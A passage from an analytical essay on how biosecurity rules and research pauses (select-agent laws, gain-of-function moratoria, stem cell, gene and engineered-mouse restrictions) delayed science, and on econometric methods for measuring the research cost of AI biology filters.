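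The same arithmetic puts a rough limit on the direct cost of compliance. If each of the 388 institutions on the 2009 register had spent $730,400 a year on the rules, the top of the government's forecast, the total would have been $283 million, less than a tenth of the $3 billion or more that the Center counted for 2007. Official forecasts like this are often too low, but this one would have to be far too low for guards, cameras and fences to account for a 3.7-fold increase. If the rules caused most of the increase, they must have done so mainly by slowing scientists down.

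There is some evidence that the rules raised the cost per paper. Some of the scientists Casman interviewed said that paperwork made their work take twice as long. If cost rises in proportion to time, that is a twofold increase, more than the adjusted figure for Ebola and less than the one for anthrax. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for the required security upgrades, which directly lowers the number of papers per dollar. These are the recollections of people who disliked the rules, but they describe how the rules could raise costs, so they are evidence against the view that the whole increase came from funding and a change of topic.

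The adjusted increase is 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola, although researchers on both worked under the same rules. Ebola work already took place in a handful of highly secure laboratories, so the laws may have changed less there. Anthrax may also have attracted a bigger share of the new money after the letters. The published averages fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the high anthrax figure is due to the rules or the funding.

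Most of the known biases push the estimate up, so 3.7 and 1.5 are probably closer to upper limits than to best guesses for how much the rules raised the cost of a paper. Neither figure measures total output, which rose because funding grew faster than papers per dollar fell. Anthrax research probably produced many fewer papers than it would have with the same funding and no new rules, but it produced more than it had before the letters. There is no historical example of the funding without the rules, since fear of bioterrorism produced both.

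### How the rules slow work in a laboratory

Getting a new researcher access to the laboratory is often the slowest step. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that in 1998 it took about a month to get clearance for the maximum-containment laboratory, where scientists in pressurised suits handle viruses such as Ebola. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a lower-level laboratory to train. For someone on a three-year contract, the extra five to eight months are 14% to 22% of the job, minus any useful work they can do while waiting.

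Shurtleff and colleagues, several of whom worked at the same institute, break down the delays at maximum-containment laboratories. Medical and behavioural screening takes one to two months or longer, and background investigations take three to 24 months. Some institutions then require a three-week training course, and all of them pair newcomers with a mentor for many supervised sessions in a protective suit. Basic research also competes for laboratory space and staff with the animal studies that regulators require before licensing a drug.

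Only part of this delay comes from the 2001 and 2002 laws. The longest background investigation is for a top secret clearance, which some government laboratories require but the select-agent rules do not. The Army added its own programme of health and reliability checks. Even without any security law, researchers would have to train, wear suits and work in cramped space, because the viruses kill people. Attributing the whole delay to the laws would repeat the mistake of counting all grant writing as a burden of regulation.

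The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the programme in 2009 after the FBI concluded that a researcher at the Army institute had sent the anthrax letters. Its committee wanted to keep the background check but objected to how it worked. Any disqualifying fact barred a person permanently, however old it was, and people could appeal only to correct a factual error. The committee also noted that making a screening process catch more dangerous people makes it reject more innocent ones, which is the same tradeoff as in setting a classifier's threshold.

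The committee's other main objection was that the same security procedures applied to more than 80 agents that varied widely in danger. It argued that this spread attention too thinly and might make the country less secure. It recommended stricter rules for the most dangerous agents and lighter ones for the rest. The government partly followed this advice in 2012, when it placed 13 agents in a top tier with extra requirements.

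Scientists were still complaining three years later. The National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015), a White House review, drew on comments from 118 people and recommended letting scientists cleared at one institution move to another without waiting for a new check. It also recommended that laboratories keep inventories but no longer have to state quantities. Because bacteria multiply, a thief needs only a trace of a culture, so recording its exact volume does little to reveal a theft. Changes like these would save scientists time with almost no loss of security. The review did not settle who should pay for security, although the answer determines whether the money comes out of research grants.

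In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. They objected to particular procedures, so much of the cost may have been avoidable.

### Research that never started

When a laboratory stops studying a pathogen, both its papers and its funding drop out of the papers-per-dollar ratio. If the least efficient laboratories leave first, the ratio can rise while the field shrinks.

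There are reported cases of this kind of loss, but no good count. John Galgiani, a microbiologist at the University of Arizona, was studying why Valley fever, a fungal lung disease, had become epidemic in southern Arizona. The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research* reported that laboratories that once sent him patient samples were destroying them instead, because the new transfer rules were so burdensome. Other scientists have suggested that many microbe collections disappeared this way. Morse replies that the CDC worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that some might have been lost anyway for lack of money.

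Later work has described these losses more fully without measuring them. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed researchers, safety officers, public health laboratories and companies. Interviewees described institutions that stopped supporting select-agent research because of the expense, fewer places for trainees and visiting scientists, and researchers who switched to unregulated topics. The interviews were too few to show how common any of this was, and Berger and colleagues concluded that "little, if any" quantitative data existed on such indirect effects. They also noted that an institution must review all its proposals to find the few that a rule covers, so the time spent depends on the total number of proposals.

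Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, argue that the rules can keep a pathogen dangerous, because vaccines and treatments come more slowly when fewer laboratories study it. The government has changed the top tier only twice since 2012, each time by adding an agent, and there are no public criteria for removing one. Wells and colleagues also note that there is no mechanism for evaluating whether the rules reduce the risk of an attack, so even less is known about the rules' benefits than about their costs. Their evidence that the rules deter research still includes the 2010 analysis by Dias and colleagues.

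### What carries over to AI limits

The 2001 attacks brought new rules and new funding at almost the same time, which makes their effects on research hard to separate. A similar problem arises in AI, where Anthropic released a more capable model and a broad biology filter on the same day. Research output could rise after such a release even if the filter blocked useful work, so an estimate based on output needs a comparison group that got the better model without the filter.

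*Klebsiella* could serve as a control because the select-agent rules clearly separate the organisms they cover from those they don't. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), the programme covers only certain agents and toxins. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that even for synthetic DNA, it covers only whole genomes, not shorter sequences. A scientist can therefore look up an organism before starting work and know whether the rules apply. With an AI filter that reacts to wording, a scientist may have to send a request to find out whether it will be blocked. When Anthropic's filter blocked nearly all biology, a *Klebsiella* researcher was about as restricted as an anthrax researcher, so no field of biology could have served as an unaffected control.

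The rules also apply only to physical material. Anyone may read, write and argue about anthrax without registering, which is why Dias and colleagues could leave review articles out of their count. A study of an AI filter would be wrong to leave them out, because a filter can interrupt any work scientists do in text, such as reviewing the literature, analysing data and drafting grant applications. It can also interrupt people who never handle a pathogen. The 13,609 people cleared in 2009 were a known population that researchers could have surveyed in full. Far more people bring biology questions to a chatbot, and most of them are not on any register.

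The two kinds of restriction also burden researchers at different times. Under the select-agent rules, much of the burden comes at the start, in security and clearances, and scientists who pass the checks can then run experiments, though with more paperwork. The cost formula for AI limits would count most of this burden as time spent on applications. Someone without verified access to an AI model faces few demands at the start but risks a block on every request. They may lose an answer or an account over a mistake with the filter, whereas a mistake with anthrax could lead to prosecution, so fear probably kept more people away from select agents than it keeps away from AI models.

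The figures 3.7 and 1.5 describe how much more money went into each paper when the rules, the funding and the kind of research all changed within a few years, so they are not valid multipliers for the cost of AI-assisted biology.

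## Estimating delay: pauses on research that makes viruses more dangerous

The select-agent laws made research on certain pathogens more expensive, but most of it continued. A pause stops research completely and later lets it restart, so the main loss to measure is time. Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading through the air between mammals. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic and to prepare vaccines and drugs, but an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, and published methods could help someone build a weapon. This research has stopped three times since 2012, each time for much longer than planned.

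### The H5N1 halt of 2012 and 2013

In the early 2000s, more than 60% of people with H5N1 bird flu died, although the virus rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands, wrote papers on versions of the virus that could spread between mammals. The journals asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, to review the drafts. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that a foreign government considered one draft too risky to post or email. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission because of dual-use risk.

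In January 2012, an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might help H5N1 spread between mammals. They didn't declare it over until January 2013, so it lasted about a year, roughly six times as long as planned. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* also calls it year-long, though *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* gives "more than 8 months". The two H5N1 studies that prompted the halt had been published by the middle of 2012, so using their publication dates to measure the delay would underestimate how long laboratory work stopped.

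Because the pause was voluntary, no agency had to list the affected projects or rule on exemptions. Anyone estimating the delay would have to ask the laboratories what work they had postponed.

### The US funding pause of 2014 to 2017

After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House announced a wider pause on October 17, 2014. It covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily between them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases, and MERS was then causing outbreaks in the Middle East. The U.S. Government (2014) said it would release no new money for such experiments. It stopped the ones it paid for under contract and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially identified 18 projects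 that might be affected.

The government intended the process to take 12 months, but it lifted the pause after 38, on December 19, 2017. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) for October show that the board expected to deliver its final advice in August 2015. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) shows that the board met to finalise that advice on May 24, 2016, nine months late. The original schedule left about two months between the advice and the new policy, but the government took 19, which accounts for 17 of the 26 extra months.

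Scientists could ask for an exception if their work was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* stresses that necessary work did not qualify unless it was also urgent. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) for November, a case at NIH went from the official managing the grant to an internal committee, then to the office of the institute's director, and finally to the director of NIH. Laboratories had about 90 days to submit their material. On November 25, 39 days into the pause, the only exceptions that NIH's Dennis Dixon knew of involved animal models of MERS and SARS, which scientists needed to develop treatments and vaccines.

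A project could also continue because officials decided that the pause didn't apply to it. A board at the CDC cleared the agency's own work on vaccines and antiviral resistance, and the Department of Agriculture cleared its bird flu projects because they used poultry, not mammals. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of such research, describes in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* how NIH scientists in mid-2016 debated a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and then allowed it to proceed. Counting only projects with formal exceptions as having continued would therefore overstate how many stayed stopped.

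Researchers complained within days. KBIA (2014), a Missouri public radio station, reported that MERS researcher Matthew Frieman called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause, with a dozen new MERS cases in recent weeks. Researchers had no small animal in which to study the disease. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said that NIH's order had also stopped projects that tracked circulating flu viruses. The government had not meant to stop surveillance, and by late November NIH had clarified this in writing to everyone who received the original letters. Coronavirus researcher Mark Denison told the board that the pause affected only a few laboratories, but significantly.

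### The 2025 order and the suspensions that followed

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus and two kinds of change to them. The order's definition covered any infectious agent or toxin and seven outcomes, including resistance to drugs, evasion of immunity and a change in which species the agent infects. The research also had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences".

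NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work two days later, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025), a second notice issued on June 18. The update ended funding for covered work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. Laboratories had until June 30 to search their projects for anything NIH had missed. NIH refused to consider requests for exceptions like the one the MERS researchers had hoped to win in 2014.

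By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, according to the Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. The group counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Officials had classified 12 of those as making an agent resistant to treatment. The group argued that most of the projects used standard techniques to find the genes behind existing resistance, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. In a letter to the White House, NIH flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

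NIH and its critics disagree about why the list was so long. The Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that agency reviewers had judged safe. In a statement published in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH replied that its staff should have listed every project that might fall under the definition, and had wrongly shortened the list by making the final judgement themselves. By NIH's own account, then, the suspensions included some projects that it might later find harmless. Anyone estimating the delay would attribute the time those projects lost to error.

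The order called for a new policy within 120 days, by early September 2025. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months later. It bans funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends "potential" cases to a new review board, which should normally decide within 90 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects paused even after the new policy came out, until NIH had issued its own rules and the review board existed.

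CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was due in mid-November 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027. If a project's review starts on one of those dates and takes the full 90 days, work that stopped in July 2025 will restart in February or April 2027, after 19 or 21 months.

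### Ways to measure delay

The most direct measure is the project-month, or one project stopped for one month. An estimator multiplies the months each project was stopped by the share of its work that had to stop, then adds up the results. If the 40 awards that NIH suspended in July 2025 all stayed fully stopped until its notice a year later, they lost 480 project-months. If NIH also suspended the other 172 awards for the same period, the total is 2,544. For this episode, finding out which awards stopped matters more than finding out the exact dates.

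A second measure is how long laboratories waited for a decision on an exemption. The wait should be counted from when work stops, because preparing the request also takes time. It should also include requests that are still open. Suppose ten laboratories apply, and after a year five have had an answer in two months and five have had none. The average wait among the decided cases is two months, but the average over all ten is already seven months and still rising. It is just as easy to leave out open requests when measuring how long researchers wait for verified access to an AI model.

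Some projects never restart because their grants run out. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the agency kept accepting applications for gain-of-function work in 2014 but couldn't release money for experiments under the pause. In 2025 it refused the applications as well. Only losses beyond the usual number count toward the pause's effect, since many grants fail in ordinary years. If half of such grants normally win renewal, 18 projects should produce nine renewals. If only six win renewal, the apparent loss is three grants, but chance alone would often shift the number of renewals by two.

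Departures need the same adjustment for normal turnover. A pause of 38 months is longer than a three-year contract, so a junior researcher who joined a laboratory in October 2014 to do a paused experiment might have left without starting it. The laboratory would then have to train someone else, so the delay would continue after the pause officially ended.

Papers are the slowest measure of delay. *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* (Ping, 2015) states that the team completed all its experiments before October 17, 2014. The paper came out during the pause but reports work from before it, so counting papers by publication year would hide the early part of the delay. Statements like this let an estimator count by the date of the experiments instead. To find papers that never appeared, the estimator has to start from grant records and look for planned experiments with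 no published result.

### A worked estimate for the 2014 pause

The 2014 pause affected 18 projects and lasted 38 months, according to records. The high estimate assumes that all 18 projects stopped completely and would otherwise have run until December 2017. The low estimate assumes that half of the projects got permission to continue after three months, roughly the time laboratories had to submit their material, and that only a quarter of each project's work fell under the pause. Both assumptions are illustrative.

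| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Projects stopped for 3 months | 9 | 0 |
| Projects stopped for 38 months | 9 | 18 |
| Share of each project's work stopped | 25% | 100% |
| Project-months lost | 92 | 684 |

The low figure is (9 × 3 + 9 × 38) × 25%, and the high figure is 18 × 38. Releasing half the projects early lowers the total from 684 to 369. The rest of the gap comes from assuming that only 25% of the work stopped. This share matters more because a project can include many experiments that the rules don't cover. NIH wrote to scientists asking which experiments were affected, so their replies would narrow the range more than an exact list of exceptions would.

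Neither figure includes scientists outside the 18 projects who changed their plans, so even 684 is not a true upper limit on the delay.

### How estimates of delay go wrong

Vague rules stop work they don't cover. Dixon told the board in 2014 that the announcement's wording could cause confusion about its scope, and the virologist John Steel asked officials to restrict only "gain of function of concern". The 2025 order was worded even more vaguely. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* argues that someone could use it to stop a school biology class. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that four days after the order, only NIH had issued guidance on how to apply it.

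Penalties strengthen this deterrent effect. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. If a scientist sees a 5% chance that officials will later object to an experiment and impose the full ban, the expected loss is 5% of 60 months, or three months of funding. Declaring the experiment in advance means a review of about three months, plus paperwork. Either way, the scientist has reason to drop any experiment worth less than three months of funding, even though it is 95% likely to be acceptable. No official list of paused projects would include that experiment, so an estimator has to survey laboratories that work near the boundary as well as those that received letters.

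Counting each paused month as a full month lost also overstates the loss, because the team can do other work. Both the 2014 pause and the 2026 policy leave most purely computational research unrestricted, so a virologist can analyse old data or model a mutation while the laboratory work waits. If this other work is 60% as valuable as the paused work, the net loss is 40% of the project-months, and the low estimate for 2014 falls from 92 to 37. A team that has specialised in one virus and bought equipment for it may recover much less of the loss.

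The harm from a month's delay also varies widely. An animal model of MERS that arrives a month after an outbreak ends can't help anyone in that outbreak, though it may help in the next. A study of how a flu protein folds may be almost as useful a year late. Tuberculosis, by contrast, kills steadily, about 1.3 million people a year by the Treatment Action Group's figure. Suppose a suspended study has a 1% chance of leading to a treatment that cuts those deaths by 1%. A year's delay then causes 130 additional deaths on average, if patients get the treatment a full year later. Often they won't wait that long, because another laboratory gets there first or a later clinical trial makes up the lost time.

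### How much the pauses held back

There is a good case that the 2014 pause did little harm. It covered about 18 projects, left out routine surveillance and allowed exceptions for urgent work. Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the board that scientists could study flu in other ways, such as comparing natural bird and human strains or altering seasonal strains that were unlikely to cause a pandemic. He said these methods usually test more samples and give more general results, though they may not answer the same questions. Because gain-of-function work also requires expensive containment, he proposed comparing a research portfolio that includes it with one that spends the same effort on alternatives. Evans (2018) similarly argues in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that different experiments can serve the same values. On this view, much of the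 684 project-months was not a loss to public health.

Later experience gives the argument some support. Reason (2025) reports that the federal panel that vetted the riskiest experiments under earlier rules reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them without changes. This could mean few experiments were dangerous enough to need vetting, or that agencies sent the panel too few. Either way, the permanent system stopped much less than the pause had.

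Critics of the pauses argue that they interrupted work that prepares countries for outbreaks. The virologist Paul Duprex told the board that makers of flu vaccines need mutations that speed up the virus's growth, and that results on how bird flu spreads inform public health decisions. The high-yield vaccine viruses in Ping's paper are an example of such vaccine work, and the statement about dates suggests that the team saw a need to show it had not broken the pause. Schultz-Cherry's stopped surveillance projects are the most direct evidence of harm, but NIH clarified the rules within six weeks, so the projects lost only weeks unless they stayed stopped afterwards. The shortage of MERS animal models was more serious, and NIH first considered exceptions for that work. The 2014 pause probably did little harm to science as a whole, but it seriously set back a few coronavirus and flu laboratories.

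It is harder to argue that the 2025 suspensions did little harm to research. They hit more than twice as many awards, with no exceptions, and about half of those awards were for work on tuberculosis, which is already widespread. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote in July 2025 that the suspensions weakened the country's ability to develop treatments and diagnostics. A year later it warned that the permanent policy would impede the response to future outbreaks, although the policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. ASM represents the scientists whose grants are at stake, and its warning about outbreaks is a forecast. The tuberculosis projects have already lost a year, and the size of that loss depends on how many of them the review board eventually clears.

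## Finding a fair comparison group: stem cells, engineered mice and AI access

The anthrax and Ebola figures are hard to interpret because new funding and new rules arrived together, and the only comparison used to account for other changes was a single bacterium. Economists have found cleaner cases, involving stem cells, patented mice and company-owned gene sequences, in which a restriction applied to one line of research but not to a very similar one. The same methods would work for studying AI filters, though AI companies hold much of the data.

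### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government restricts one field of research and leaves a similar field alone.

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 200 | 220 | +20 |
| Unrestricted field | 200 | 280 | +80 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −60 |

The comparison field grew by 80 papers. If the restricted field would have grown as much without the restriction, it would have reached 280 papers a year, so the restriction reduced its output by 60 papers a year, or 21%. A simple before-and-after comparison would not show such a loss, because the restricted field still grew.

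This estimate assumes that the two fields would have moved in parallel without the restriction. Researchers can't observe the restricted field without its restriction, so they look at earlier years instead. If the two fields had grown at the same pace for a decade, the assumption is plausible. If the restricted field was already falling behind, some of the 60 papers are due to whatever was holding it back. Even a long period of parallel growth can't rule out some other event that affected only one field in the year the restriction began.

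The estimate is also right only if the restriction doesn't affect the comparison field. Suppose each field would have published 250 papers without the restriction, and its only effect was that scientists wrote 30 papers in the comparison field instead of the restricted one. The table would look the same and the estimate would still be 60, although the restricted field lost only 30 papers and science as a whole lost none. Each paper that moved counts twice, as a loss in the restricted field and as growth in the comparison field.

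### Stem cells: a large loss that shrank

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. A laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, by a method that destroys embryos. In August 2001, President Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing lines of these cells but not on new ones. States and private donors could still fund research on any line, but a laboratory with both federal and other funding had to keep the two sets of work physically separate.

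*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. RNA interference was also a US breakthrough of 1998 that scientists considered very promising, and its techniques are so different that laboratories could not easily switch from one field to the other. The three economists counted how many papers each year cited 16 important early papers on stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. They then measured how far US scientists fell behind foreign ones in building on the stem cell papers, subtracting any change in the same gap for RNA interference.

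US follow-on research was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007, though the shortfall in 2007 itself was no longer statistically significant. If every year counts equally, the shortfalls add up to almost three years of expected work (0.51 + 2 × 0.59 + 4 × 0.29 = 2.85), and a return to the normal pace would not by itself make up that work.

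The fall's early start is a weakness in the evidence. Papers take six months to a year to appear, so an announcement in August 2001 can explain little of that year's drop. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze the stem cell proposals that NIH had invited. That is plausible, but a poorly matched comparison field could also produce an early fall. They had only three earlier years in which to check that the two fields had moved together.

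The result also depends on the choice of control. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, US work on human embryonic cells did clearly worse only in 2002 and 2003. They had rejected this control in advance because scientists could easily switch to that research. But switching would have made the estimated loss larger, as in the invented example, and the estimate was smaller. Perhaps the policy also discouraged work on adult and animal stem cells, since many laboratories used both kinds of cell. Or the United States may have been falling behind in stem cell research for other reasons, in which case the main estimate is too high.

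Output dropped by about 33% at the top 25 US universities and 46% at other US institutions. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while the rest did not. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donations by 2006. The number of papers US scientists wrote with foreign partners fell only in 2001.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on total US output. US scientists contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same as their share for RNA interference. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers it counted came out in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so even a severe early slump would barely show in the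 total. Comparing shares is also a weaker test, because equal shares show that nothing was lost only if the United States would have had the same share in both fields without the policy.

Vakili and colleagues explain how the field recovered. State governments provided $250 million for this research in 2007 alone, and work became concentrated in the states that paid, with California producing 30% of US papers. This recovery had a cost, since the states could have spent that money on other things. Almost 30% of US papers also had foreign co-authors, mostly from countries with permissive rules. Countries with stricter rules, many of which made the research illegal, produced 28% of other stem cell papers but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Some of that gap may reflect a lack of interest in countries where many people object to the research, but it suggests that the US policy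 did limited damage partly because it left legal ways around it.

### Gene sequences: time that researchers did not make up

Around 2000, the company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to read all human genes. The public project released its sequences freely. For genes that only Celera had read, Celera sold access and required commercial users to negotiate a licence. These restrictions lasted two years at most, and everyone knew they would be temporary, because the public project was due to read the same genes by 2003.

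Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, tested whether even such a short restriction slowed research. By 2009, Celera's 1,682 genes had appeared in an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests were available for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

These raw gaps exaggerate the harm. The public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first, which left Celera with less interesting ones. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33, so well over half of it came from differences between the genes rather than from the restriction. The same problem will affect any comparison between researchers with and without verified access to an AI model, because the two groups differed before anyone got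 access.

Williams dealt with this in two further ways. The first was to follow each gene over time. Publications rose in the first year after a gene became public and stayed higher. The second was to compare Celera's genes only with each other. The public project reached 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes came first, so the order was close to random. Across all three approaches, Williams estimated the reduction in research and products at roughly 20% to 30%.

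Scientists were soon publishing on the 2002 and 2003 genes at the same rate, but the genes that came out in 2003 still had fewer known links to diseases and other traits in 2008. The data fit a simple model in which one more year of restriction puts knowledge permanently one year behind, though they don't prove it. Someone who counted only the new papers each year would conclude that the field had recovered.

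Academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial research, but the terms confused people. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure she could share the data with her own graduate students. Williams also warns that researchers may have moved to other genes, so the 20% to 30% figure may overstate the loss to science as a whole. Celera's entry may also have sped up the sequencing of the genome, so science could have gained overall even though the licence terms slowed work on particular genes.

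### Engineered mice: who arrives when access opens

Scientists study human diseases in mice with altered genes. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making them. Cre-lox mice have genes that scientists can switch on or off in a chosen tissue, and Onco mice have genes that cause cancer. A researcher who wanted to share one of these mice had to sign a licence, pay a fee, report to DuPont every year and give the company a claim on any commercial product that resulted. Agreements between NIH and DuPont in 1998 and 1999 replaced these terms with a simple, free licence for academics.

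The working paper *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) matched more than 2,000 mice to the articles that first described them and counted later citations to those articles. The controls were mainly "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene by a method the agreements did not cover. After the agreements, citations to the Cre-lox and Onco articles rose by 24% relative to the controls. If the effect runs equally in both directions, the old terms had reduced follow-on research by about 19% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.24). The gain was 17% in the years to 2003 and 34.5% from 2004 to 2006, so a study that stopped in 2003 would have found only about half the later effect.

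Newcomers produced most of the growth in citations. Citations of a given mouse article rose by 28% among senior scientists who had never cited it before, and by 11% among those who had. Among newcomers, citations rose by 44% for Cre-lox mice, which few outsiders could get before 1998. The rise was smaller for Onco mice, probably because a large non-profit supplier was already offering them in defiance of DuPont's terms.

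The newcomers also worked on different things. Murray and colleagues measured this by counting keywords that no earlier paper on the same mouse had used, as the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains. New keywords normally become rarer as a topic matures, and they did for knock-out mice. But after the agreements, they became more common again for the mice that DuPont's terms had restricted. The final version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) reported the same pattern of new researchers and more varied research, and found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice.

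Research on biological resource centres suggests the same. MIT News describes these government-funded collections as "living libraries" that keep cells and other materials and supply them to scientists. Furman and Stern (2007), in *A Penny for your Quotes?*, asked whether putting a material in such a centre leads to more research with it. Scientists are more likely to deposit materials that others want, so a simple comparison of deposited and undeposited ones would mislead. Instead, they linked each material to the article that first described it and compared that article's citations over time with those of neighbouring articles in the same journal. Follow-on research increased after a deposit. Many owners of these materials were willing to share them, so ordinary inconvenience was probably enough to hold research back.

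### Limits that had nothing to do with danger

The stem cell policy came from moral objections to destroying embryos, and the limits on mice and genes came from property rights. None of these restrictions was meant to prevent an attack or keep anyone out for security reasons, so the studies provide no evidence on whether the benefits of a safety restriction outweigh its harm to science. A stem cell scientist who found a private donor was also using a route that the policy deliberately left open, whereas a biologist who gets around an AI filter may be using one that the developer wants to close.

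The methods still apply because a laboratory that can't get something it needs loses the same work whatever the reason. The percentages don't carry over, because a scientist who couldn't get a Cre-lox mouse had few substitutes, whereas one blocked by an AI filter can often try another model. The uneven losses are more likely to recur, because they came from differences in money and connections. A measurement that covers only established users of AI would miss people like those who gained most when the mice became available.

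### Virology against a less filtered field

The closest AI equivalent of the stem cell study would compare virology, which Anthropic's filter still blocks, with a field that it rarely blocks. Papers and grants are public, but choosing the comparison field also requires figures on how often the filter stops requests in each field, which Anthropic holds. Ecology might work if the filter rarely stops requests there and AI is about as useful to ecologists as to virologists, but neither condition is certain. A field further from virology is less likely to trigger the filter but also less likely to have followed similar trends.

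New US rules on gain-of-function research are the main threat to a comparison between virologists and ecologists. They are dated July 2026, only weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, and they affect virologists far more than ecologists. A fall in American virology could therefore come from either the rules or the AI filter. Comparing virologists and ecologists outside the United States would reduce the problem, because the filter applies to them too and most of them don't depend on American grants.

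Any effect on the number of papers published would probably also be too small to detect. If 20% of virologists use the filtered model for 10% of their work, and the filter makes that work 25% less productive, the field loses 0.5% of its output. In a field that publishes 5,000 papers a year, that is 25 papers, while the annual total varies by about 70 through chance alone. Researchers would detect the effect much sooner by surveying the model's users about hours lost.

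### The filter change of August 2026

An event study tracks an outcome week by week before and after a dated change. The revised biology filter of August 7, 2026 suits this design because it helped some users and not others. After the revision, doctors doing clinical research could get answers from Fable 5, while virologists' requests still went to a weaker model. The virologists can be the control group, even though they are the more restricted group. If the doctors' weekly time on some standard task fell from 10 hours to 8 while the virologists' fell from 10 to 9.5, the estimated saving would be 1.5 hours a week.

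Anthropic holds the weekly counts of requests and fallbacks for each user. Users would have to supply the hours, ideally from records they kept at the time. The 85% drop in blocking that Anthropic published was measured only in its own tests. A study would need the actual drop for each group of users and its effect on their work.

New models are the biggest threat to this comparison. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, which leaves at most eight weeks after the change before a new model affects the results. From then on, clinical researchers had a better model while virologists' blocked requests still went to Opus, so the gap between the two groups would have widened even if the filter stayed the same. Starting the comparison at the June launch could make the gap look too small, because by August Anthropic had also replaced the fallback model with a stronger one, which helped anyone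 whose requests were still blocked. Releases from other companies could affect either group.

The announcement may also have brought back biologists who had given up on Fable 5 in June. If they use it differently from those who stayed, average results would change even if no individual's results did. Tracking only biologists who used the model throughout avoids this problem, but it leaves out the returning users, who may have lost the most.

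### Staggered admission to verified access

When a company admits researchers to a verified access programme in batches, those still waiting can serve as a control group for those already admitted. This is like comparing the genes that became public in 2002 with those that followed in 2003. Anthropic has a suitable programme, which gives life scientists versions of its models with looser limits on biology. The company would have to supply the dates of application and admission, and both groups would have to report their hours and results before and after admission.

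The order of admission is unlikely to be as random as it was for the genes. A company may start with famous institutions, or with the laboratories that complain most because the filter hurts them most. Researchers also tend to apply when they are about to start a new project, so their use of AI would have risen anyway. Comparing applicants only with others who applied in the same month removes some of this bias.

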